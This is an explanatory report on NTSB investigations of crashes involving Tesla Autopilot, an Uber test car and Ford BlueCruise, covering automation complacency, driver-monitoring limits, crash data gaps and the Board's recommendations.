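Tesla had already changed its software in September 2016. On main roads at higher speeds, the first warning now came after two or three minutes, and a driver who received three warnings temporarily lost Autosteer. For comparison, the NTSB cited a forthcoming United Nations rule that required lane-keeping systems to warn the driver after 15 seconds and deactivate after a minute.

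### Culver City, Delray Beach and Mountain View

By March 2019 the Board had begun investigating three more crashes involving Teslas on Autopilot. In the first, in January 2018, a Model S was following another vehicle on a freeway in Culver City, California, when that vehicle changed lanes to avoid a parked fire truck. The Tesla accelerated and hit the truck at about 31 mph, but nobody was hurt. This time the Board included Autopilot's design in the probable cause itself, along with the driver's inattention and overreliance on the system.

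The crash at Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019 closely resembled the one at Williston. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes how a truck pulled out of a farm's access road across the path of a Tesla Model 3. The car went under the trailer and its driver died. He had switched Autopilot on only about ten seconds earlier. Better monitoring might have done little in so short a time, but if Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, he would have been driving himself. The Board listed as contributing factors Tesla's failure to restrict the system and NHTSA's failure to develop the verification method the Board had asked for in 2017.

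The Mountain View crash tested torque sensing more severely. On 23 March 2018 Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, was driving a Model X south on Highway 101 in California. Autopilot had been on for almost 19 minutes when it steered left into the gore, the paved wedge between the through lanes and a carpool exit. With no vehicle ahead to follow, the car accelerated towards its set speed of 75 mph and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. An earlier crash had crushed the attenuator, a buffer in front of the barrier, and the state had not replaced it. The Almanac, a local newspaper, reported that Huang would probably have survived if the attenuator had been replaced.

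The Board concluded that a game active on Huang's phone had probably distracted him. Autopilot had given him two visual warnings and one chime to put his hands on the wheel, all more than 15 minutes before the crash. In the final minute it detected his hands for 34 seconds, though not in the last six. A torque-based monitoring system would therefore have rated him as engaged for more than half of that minute. He had also told his family that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier before, so ignorance of the system's limits does not explain his reliance on it very well, and another warning in the manual would have added little to what he knew.

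In February 2020 the Board concluded that the crash occurred because Autopilot's limitations led it to steer the car into the gore area, and because Huang was distracted and relied too heavily on Autopilot, so he did not respond. It also found that Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring contributed to the crash. CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations of Today’s ADAS Systems* (2020) reports that the Board made nine new recommendations and warned that federal oversight was insufficient.

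Two of the nine recommendations concerned driver monitoring systems, which infer whether a driver is paying attention. H-20-3 asked NHTSA to work with SAE International, an engineering standards body, on performance standards for these systems. The standards were to minimize driver disengagement, prevent automation complacency and account for foreseeable misuse. H-20-4 asked NHTSA to require a system meeting those standards in every new passenger vehicle with Level 2 automation. In 2017 the Board had relied on manufacturers to improve monitoring themselves, but Tesla had never formally replied.

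"Foreseeable misuse" means wrong use that a designer can predict from ordinary human behaviour. A manufacturer that accepts this idea cannot meet its responsibility just by giving a warning. Tesla described Autopilot as a "beta" product at its release. The Board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, said at the meeting that if a system has known bugs, it is "pretty foreseeable that somebody's going to have a problem with it", and that Tesla then says it warned them (GlobalSpec, *Tesla crash*). The Board had made the same objection to Boeing five months earlier, though drivers have far less training than pilots.

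### Tesla's answer and the 40% figure

Tesla maintained that Autopilot made driving safer overall. After the Williston crash, it said the death was the first known in just over 130 million miles driven on Autopilot, compared with one for every 94 million miles driven in the United States. But one death is too few to establish a rate, and the national figure includes motorcycles, old cars and many roads where few people use Autopilot.

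While the investigation of the Mountain View crash was still open, Tesla said the government had found that Autopilot cut crash rates by as much as 40%. GlobalSpec reports that the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to the investigation (an outside organisation that supplies technical help) for releasing information the NTSB had not yet vetted.

The 40% figure came from the report with which NHTSA closed its investigation in 2017. NHTSA found that Teslas had 1.3 airbag deployments per million miles before Tesla installed Autosteer and 0.8 after. It counted all driving, whether or not Autosteer was on. In May 2018 the agency said that it had not assessed Autosteer's effectiveness. Quality Control Systems, a research firm that had sued for the underlying data, reported in 2019 that NHTSA had complete mileage for only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars. For many of the others, miles driven before the installation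 were missing, which made the earlier crash rate look too high. Among those 5,714 cars, the rate rose by about 59% after installation.

That subset is small and may be unrepresentative, so it does not show that Autosteer causes crashes, but it does leave the 40% figure without support. In its Williston report, the NTSB had said that judging the benefits of such systems required reliable data on how many miles people drive with them on, and it asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report those miles (H-17-40).

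### The Uber test car in Tempe

Five days before the Mountain View crash, on the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system. Unlike Autopilot, this system handled all the driving, including turns and traffic lights, on routes that Uber had mapped in advance. A paid operator sat behind the wheel to intervene if it failed.

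The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the system classified Herzberg, using its radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light):

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
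| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle or unknown object, alternating | stationary or along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors thus detected her in plenty of time. But each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving steadily across the road. It then predicted her path from what an object of the new type would usually do, and a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would usually travel along the lane. Uber had also not programmed the system to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk, although it trained its operators to watch for people doing so.

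The system recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so it had programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, during which the system checked the hazard and the operator could take over. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake only if it could avoid the collision entirely within set limits, mainly a maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gently, without braking hard to make the impact less severe. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

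Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber had set them to switch off whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

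### The operator and her employer

That left the operator to prevent the crash, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. A camera facing her showed that, for 34% of the time the car was moving, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the previous lap, along the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. In roughly the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. She looked down again six seconds before the impact, looked up one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The Board estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

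The Board had much stronger evidence of complacency in the Uber crash than at Williston. Uber required operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and the video shows how far the operator fell short of that standard, without anyone having to infer it from the crash. Her behavior satisfies Parasuraman and Manzey's definition of complacency. It is harder to establish that reliable automation made her careless. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, which fits the theory, but a show was streaming from the start of the drive, and some people would watch a show at work regardless of how reliable the automation had been. The Board called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which is reasonable as a general statement but less certain as an explanation of one person's behavior.

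Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more test cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car. The NTSB pointed out that the second person had also helped watch the road, and that their presence had reminded the driver of her duties. The sole operator now had to look away from the road at times to use the tablet.

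Uber recorded its operators on video, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking its ban on phones and dismissed nine. But managers seldom checked the recordings unless someone had reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's. Uber had no safety division and no formal safety plan. The Board gave the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

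The differences between a paid operator and a car owner affected what the Board could ask for. The Uber operator had three weeks of training, a rule against phones and an employer who could watch her, and she was there because the system was expected to make mistakes. An owner has bought a finished product, may never open the manual, and is monitored only by the car. After the Tesla crashes, the Board therefore asked for changes to the cars. It asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system, a company-wide routine for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work (H-19-52). It asked NHTSA to require companies to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments, including the plans for monitoring operators (H-19-47 and H-19-48). By then, Uber had gone back to two people per car, added a camera that sounded a chime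 when the driver looked away for several seconds, and stopped suppressing emergency braking.

### How much came from aircraft and ships

All this closely resembles the Board's earlier cases, but that is weak evidence that those cases influenced its later findings. The main text of the Williston report cites academic research, including the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, to support its statement that people are poor at monitoring automation. It cites none of the NTSB's own aviation or marine reports. The *Royal Majesty* investigators had also drawn on that experiment, so the two reports may agree because they share a source.

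The Williston report discusses aviation in a separate statement that Christopher Hart wrote and Robert Sumwalt joined. Both had been on the Board for the Asiana 214 investigation. Hart wrote that aviation had learned from experience not to automate "because we can", and that the Williston crash showed what happens when designers neglect the human element. He objected to the name "Autopilot" because airline pilots know they still have work to do when an autopilot is on, but the public may assume that drivers don't. The Board did not adopt these views as findings.

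NTSB staff members Poland and Bruce also made the comparison in *NTSB Investigative Process for Crashes Involving Highly Automated Systems* (2017). They described Williston and Asiana 214 and wrote that operators' misunderstanding of their systems was common to many investigations. They finished the paper before the Williston report and drew no conclusion about that crash. They did document that the Board uses the same investigative process and laboratories for every kind of transport.

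In its Tempe report, the NTSB's discussion of complacency explicitly cites its 1997 report on the *Royal Majesty*, research on aviation crashes and air traffic control, and its own findings from Williston and Culver City. The NTSB also drew on aviation for the safety management system it wanted from Uber, taking the system's four components from the FAA.

In *What Accident Investigation Has Taught Us*, a talk in Oslo six months before the Tempe report, the Board's Jana Price (2019) compared Williston with Eastern 401, Scandinavian 901, Asiana 214, the *Royal Majesty* and the Washington subway, and asked which lessons from those older cases would transfer to cars. She also listed the differences. An American airline pilot has more than 1,500 hours of flying and training and a proficiency check every six months, while a private motorist has between zero and 50 hours of practice and no further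 checks.

Pilots, like the Eastern crew, also usually have more time to react than drivers, and ships' officers have even more. Price gave the example of a 2008 flight on which both pilots fell asleep, flew 26 miles past their destination, woke up and turned back. At Tempe, even an attentive driver would have had only a few seconds. Airliners also carry two pilots, while most cars have one driver, although extra people don't always prevent an accident, since Asiana 214 crashed with three pilots in the cockpit.

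These differences affect what the Board recommends more than how it explains accidents. After the airline and ship accidents, the Board asked for both better training and better design. Price thought the design recommendations applied broadly, but that training recommendations suited industries with highly trained users and close regulation. She noted that after Williston the Board made no recommendations about users.

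## Ford's hands-free system and the limits of camera monitoring, 2020 to 2026

By 2024 Ford was selling cars with the two safeguards the Board had recommended to other carmakers after the Williston crash. Its hands-free system, BlueCruise, worked only on highways that Ford had approved, and a camera tracked where the driver was looking. The Board had not sent Ford those recommendations because Ford made no cars with partial automation at the time. Then, eight days apart, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, and three people died. Neither driver braked or steered, which raised the question of whether the Board's safeguards were enough.

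The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) describes two BlueCruise modes. The hands-required mode works on most roads with clear lane markings, at up to 113 mph. The hands-free mode works only on certain mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps, at up to 80 mph. In both modes, a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looks away from the road for five straight seconds, the car warns him. If he still doesn't look back, the warnings become more urgent, and eventually the car slows to about 6 mph or stops.

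### The two crashes

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a man was driving a Ford home to Houston on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, at about 75 mph in a 70 mph zone. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane. The NTSB could not establish why, but the Honda driver's blood alcohol was probably nearly four times the Texas legal limit. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds. A driver further ahead had seen it and changed lanes. The Ford driver, who was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station, hit the Honda and killed its driver. Police found no sign that the Ford driver was intoxicated.

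In the early hours of 3 March, a 23-year-old woman drove through a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia at 72 mph, where the limit was 45. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Her Ford hit the Elantra, and the drivers of both stopped cars died. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, against a legal limit of 0.08, and a blood test also found the active ingredient of cannabis. At her speed, she could have seen the Elantra for about five seconds before hitting it, compared with nearly eight at the speed limit. A car ahead of her swerved around the stopped vehicles and may have hidden them for part of that time.

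The Board named overreliance on BlueCruise in both probable causes. In San Antonio, overreliance led to distraction, probably by the navigation screen. In Philadelphia, the Board listed the driver's impairment first, then her distraction, probably by a phone, which it attributed to her overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise. Her speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-control feature properly with BlueCruise also contributed. That feature adjusts the cruising speed to limits detected from signs and maps, but it was optional, and drivers could set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit, or 65 mph where she crashed. She was driving 27 mph over the limit, so she must have had the feature switched off.

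The cars' other safeguards were weak in these conditions. Ford designed its adaptive cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles above 65 mph because it worried that the car would mistake a sign or a bridge for a vehicle and brake suddenly. Ford does not disclose this in the owner's manual. Ford also told investigators that it would not expect the current generation of automatic emergency braking, a separate system, to react to a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence level of zero, when emergency braking required a level of five.

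Starting in September 2029, a federal rule will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. At higher speeds, up to about 90 mph, the car only has to apply the brakes. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. Based on one study of crash data, reducing the impact speed from 74 to 39 mph would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to under 1%.

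### What the camera counted as attention

The San Antonio car recorded the driver's gaze five times a second for the last five seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Looking at | Duration (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | central screen | 1.4 |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | road | 0.4 |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | central screen | 1.6 |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | road | 0.4 |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | central screen | 1.0 |
| 0.2 to 0 | road | 0.2 |

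The driver spent four seconds looking at the screen and one looking at the road. (Elsewhere in its report, the NTSB gives the road glances a total of 0.4 seconds, but the separate glances add up to 1.0.) Ford's system reset its five-second timer whenever it detected a look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds. All three of his road glances were long enough to reset it, and his longest look at the screen was 1.6 seconds, so the car gave no warning and recorded him as attentive throughout. The car travelled about 175 feet during that 1.6-second look.

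It is unclear whether the driver could have recognized the danger in 0.4 seconds. The NTSB cites laboratory work in which people spotted obvious hazards after watching less than half a second of video, but half the scenes contained a hazard. In another study, only 1% of the scenes contained one, and people missed it 57% of the time. Driving on a quiet highway at night is much more like the second study, because hazards are rare.

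The car had warned him twice before, at 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds and possibly eight. The NTSB added those two periods to the final four seconds and concluded that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That slightly overstates the recorded time, because most of the look that set off the first warning came before the last 30 seconds. Leaving that part out gives 10 to 13 seconds, plus any looks away that the car did not record.

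Even the lower figure reaches the limit set by Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety. To earn its top ratings, a car must detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within 30, and the count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two full seconds. The car must also warn after a single look away of three seconds, whereas Ford's system allowed five. None of the San Antonio driver's last three looks at the screen would have triggered the three-second warning, so only the running total could have caught them. It is uncertain whether it would have done so in time. He may have looked at the road for two seconds between the recorded periods, which would have restarted Euro NCAP's count as well. The requirements the NTSB cites also date from 2025, three years after Ford built the car.

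In the Philadelphia crash, the car's system recorded the driver as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds before impact. But the camera also saved one photograph, taken two seconds before impact, that showed her holding a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel.

Investigators tested the system in November 2024 at a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan. They sat a man in a parked Mach-E, matched his position to the photograph and had him hold a phone at the top of the wheel. When he looked at the phone, held upright or sideways, the system classified his gaze as directed at the windshield, the only zone it counted as attentive. When he looked at a marker on top of the wheel with no phone there, the system correctly classified his gaze as directed at the instruments. The camera can estimate the direction of a driver's gaze, but from the steering column it can't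 see an object between the top of the wheel and the windshield. If a phone is held high enough to be in the same direction as the road, the system can't tell which of the two the driver is looking at.

The test involved one man, three inches taller than the driver, in a stationary car. It showed that the blind spot exists but not what she was doing, and the NTSB had neither her phone nor an interview with her. The Board still reasoned that she probably held the phone in a way meant to avoid warnings, and that this pointed to overreliance. It had no direct evidence of that motive, and with that much alcohol in her blood she might have failed to notice the Elantra in any car.

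The evidence from San Antonio is much better, because the gaze record measures the driver's monitoring directly. Drivers also look at navigation screens in ordinary cars, but few could look away for four seconds out of five at 75 mph without drifting out of their lane, so the automation probably made the San Antonio driver's behaviour possible.

### Detecting lapses or preventing them

For its wider argument, the Board again relied on the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, which showed that people monitor automation poorly. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, Board chair Jennifer Homendy added a 2001 study in which air traffic controllers were worse at detecting conflicts between aircraft when they only monitored the traffic than when they controlled it. Homendy said that she uses adaptive cruise control in her own Subaru but avoids lane centering because "I will get distracted".

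The NTSB argued that knowing a system does not protect a driver. Experience may even make drivers complacent, as they learn which roads the car can usually handle without them. The NTSB wrote that unfamiliarity was not a factor in either Ford crash. That is well supported for San Antonio, where the driver had bought the car new and it had covered nearly 12,000 miles. For Philadelphia it goes beyond the evidence, because the NTSB wrote in the same report that investigators could not determine how well the driver knew BlueCruise.

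If drivers who understand the system still stop watching, more instructions will not help much. Warnings from the car have limits too. In *Finding Windows of Opportunity* (2025), Mueller and colleagues found that drivers using a system that required hands on the wheel received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. Homendy said that drivers learn the sequence of warnings and do other things in the gaps. The NTSB therefore concluded that designing a system to keep drivers engaged is a stronger approach than detecting their lapses.

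Much of the evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. Its best-known result, from Cicchino (2024), is that cars with partial automation did not crash less often than the same or similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. The IIHS concluded that partial automation is mainly a convenience. But the study covered only Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017, a narrow and ageing sample. It also compared cars by their equipment, so it can't isolate what happens while the automation is on. Nor does the lack of a reduction show that partial automation increases crashes.

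The studies of behaviour bear more directly on design. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed owners of cars from three manufacturers and found that between 12% and 52%, depending on the make, were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving. The more comfortable owners reported doing more things other than driving. But these are owners' own accounts, and buyers of different makes may differ before they use the systems. Reagan and colleagues (2025) avoided some of that problem by following drivers through a four-week trial. Drivers did considerably more non-driving tasks with a newer system, which steered for longer stretches without interruption, than with an older one from the same company. This is awkward for carmakers, because making a system smoother may encourage drivers to do other things.

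The NTSB's clearest example of engagement by design is shared steering, in which the car steers less exactly and yields more easily to the driver's hands, so the driver can feel that his steering is needed. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) found that this improved engagement but made lane keeping less precise. The NTSB acknowledges that the benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel. BlueCruise allowed drivers to make small steering corrections, but neither driver was making any before the crash. The evidence is therefore stronger for keeping drivers' hands on the wheel than for any particular way of keeping a hands-free driver engaged, though the Board did not ask Ford to abandon hands-free driving.

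### Why Tesla accounts for 85% of reported crashes

Since July 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which partial automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The requirement covers crashes that kill someone, send someone to the hospital, involve a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or require a tow. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35.

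The reports don't show that Teslas crash about 70 times as often, because a company can only report the crashes it knows about. Tesla's cars send it data automatically, and that data was the source for 83% of its reports. Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB investigators called. Since Ford took that long to learn of two fatal crashes, it probably never heard of many minor ones. The NTSB concluded that the database probably understates the number of such crashes.

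The counts also lack the denominator that the Board had asked for in 2017, the miles driven with the system on (H-17-40). A company with more cars on the road, or whose customers use the automation more, will have more crashes even if its system is equally safe. Ford evidently counts these miles, since Dnistran reported in December 2026, in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, that its customers had passed a billion. But dividing an incomplete list of crashes by a billion miles would produce a misleadingly low rate.

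Even when a manufacturer knows about a crash, the data may be missing. In the San Antonio car, the module that should have recorded what BlueCruise detected saved nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that a loss of power was the cause, though the car's hazard lights were flashing when police arrived. In both cases, investigators needed Ford's help to establish that BlueCruise had been on.

### The recommendations and the response

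The Board made six new recommendations. It asked Ford to make its monitoring add up short distractions over time, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone, and warn drivers sooner (H-26-5). It also asked Ford to require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is, since drivers could switch it off, and to set tighter limits on speeding (H-26-6). The Board asked NHTSA to require the same kind of monitoring in every new car with partial automation (H-26-4), along with automatic crash notification to the manufacturer (H-26-2) and recording of automation data (H-26-3). It asked the Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, for guidelines on the design of these systems, including maximum speeds and ways to keep drivers engaged (H-26-1).

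It also closed six older recommendations:

| Recommendation | Request | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H-17-37 | Department of Transportation to define the crash data needed | Unacceptable; replaced by H-26-3 |
| H-17-39 | NHTSA to use that definition for new cars | Unacceptable; replaced by H-26-3 |
| H-17-40 | NHTSA to require standard reports of crashes and miles driven | Unacceptable; replaced by H-26-3 |
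| H-20-3 | NHTSA to develop monitoring standards with SAE | Acceptable; replaced by H-26-4 |
| H-20-4 | NHTSA to require monitoring that meets them | Acceptable; replaced by H-26-4 |
| H-20-7 | SAE to work with NHTSA on those standards | Unacceptable; no response |

The Board had lost patience with NHTSA over data recording. NHTSA had planned to propose recording requirements for partial automation but dropped the plan in 2025. The Board was kinder about driver monitoring because NHTSA was still doing research and had said that it could write standards without SAE, which had shown little interest. The Board rated this response "acceptable," which was generous given that there was still no American standard six years after the request. In its six replacement recommendations, the Board no longer asks for the miles driven with automation on, which are needed to turn crash counts into rates.

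European rules already cover much of what the Board wants. The European Union has required a system that warns distracted drivers in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. It also requires crash recorders to store the state of a car's safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. American crash recorder rules still omit automation data. Euro NCAP sets stricter and more detailed limits on glances and includes detection of a phone held high on the wheel, but these are conditions for a good rating, not legal requirements.

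In its first reply, Ford pointed out that one of the drivers had been drinking and said it would give the recommendations "serious consideration", according to Shepardson, who covered the Board meeting for Reuters. NHTSA said it would review the recommendations and that it had three BlueCruise investigations open. Homendy said both crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of the system. In letters of 14 April, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford, NHTSA and the Department of Transportation to reply within 90 days.

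Ford has meanwhile continued to expand the system. Levin's *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* describes a second generation of BlueCruise, announced in December 2026, that will handle highway interchanges and merges. Ford plans to extend it to other roads and eventually to whole journeys, where it would handle traffic lights and pedestrians while the driver still supervises. If it works well, drivers will have fewer reminders that they are needed, the pattern Reagan and colleagues found.

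The NTSB is also investigating a newer crash, in which a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a 76-year-old woman. *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the driver had switched on Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to the floor, and that the car was going more than 70 mph when it crashed. These findings are preliminary and do not include a probable cause. Whatever the driver's reason for overriding the automation, it is not clear that a camera that detects inattention would have stopped him.
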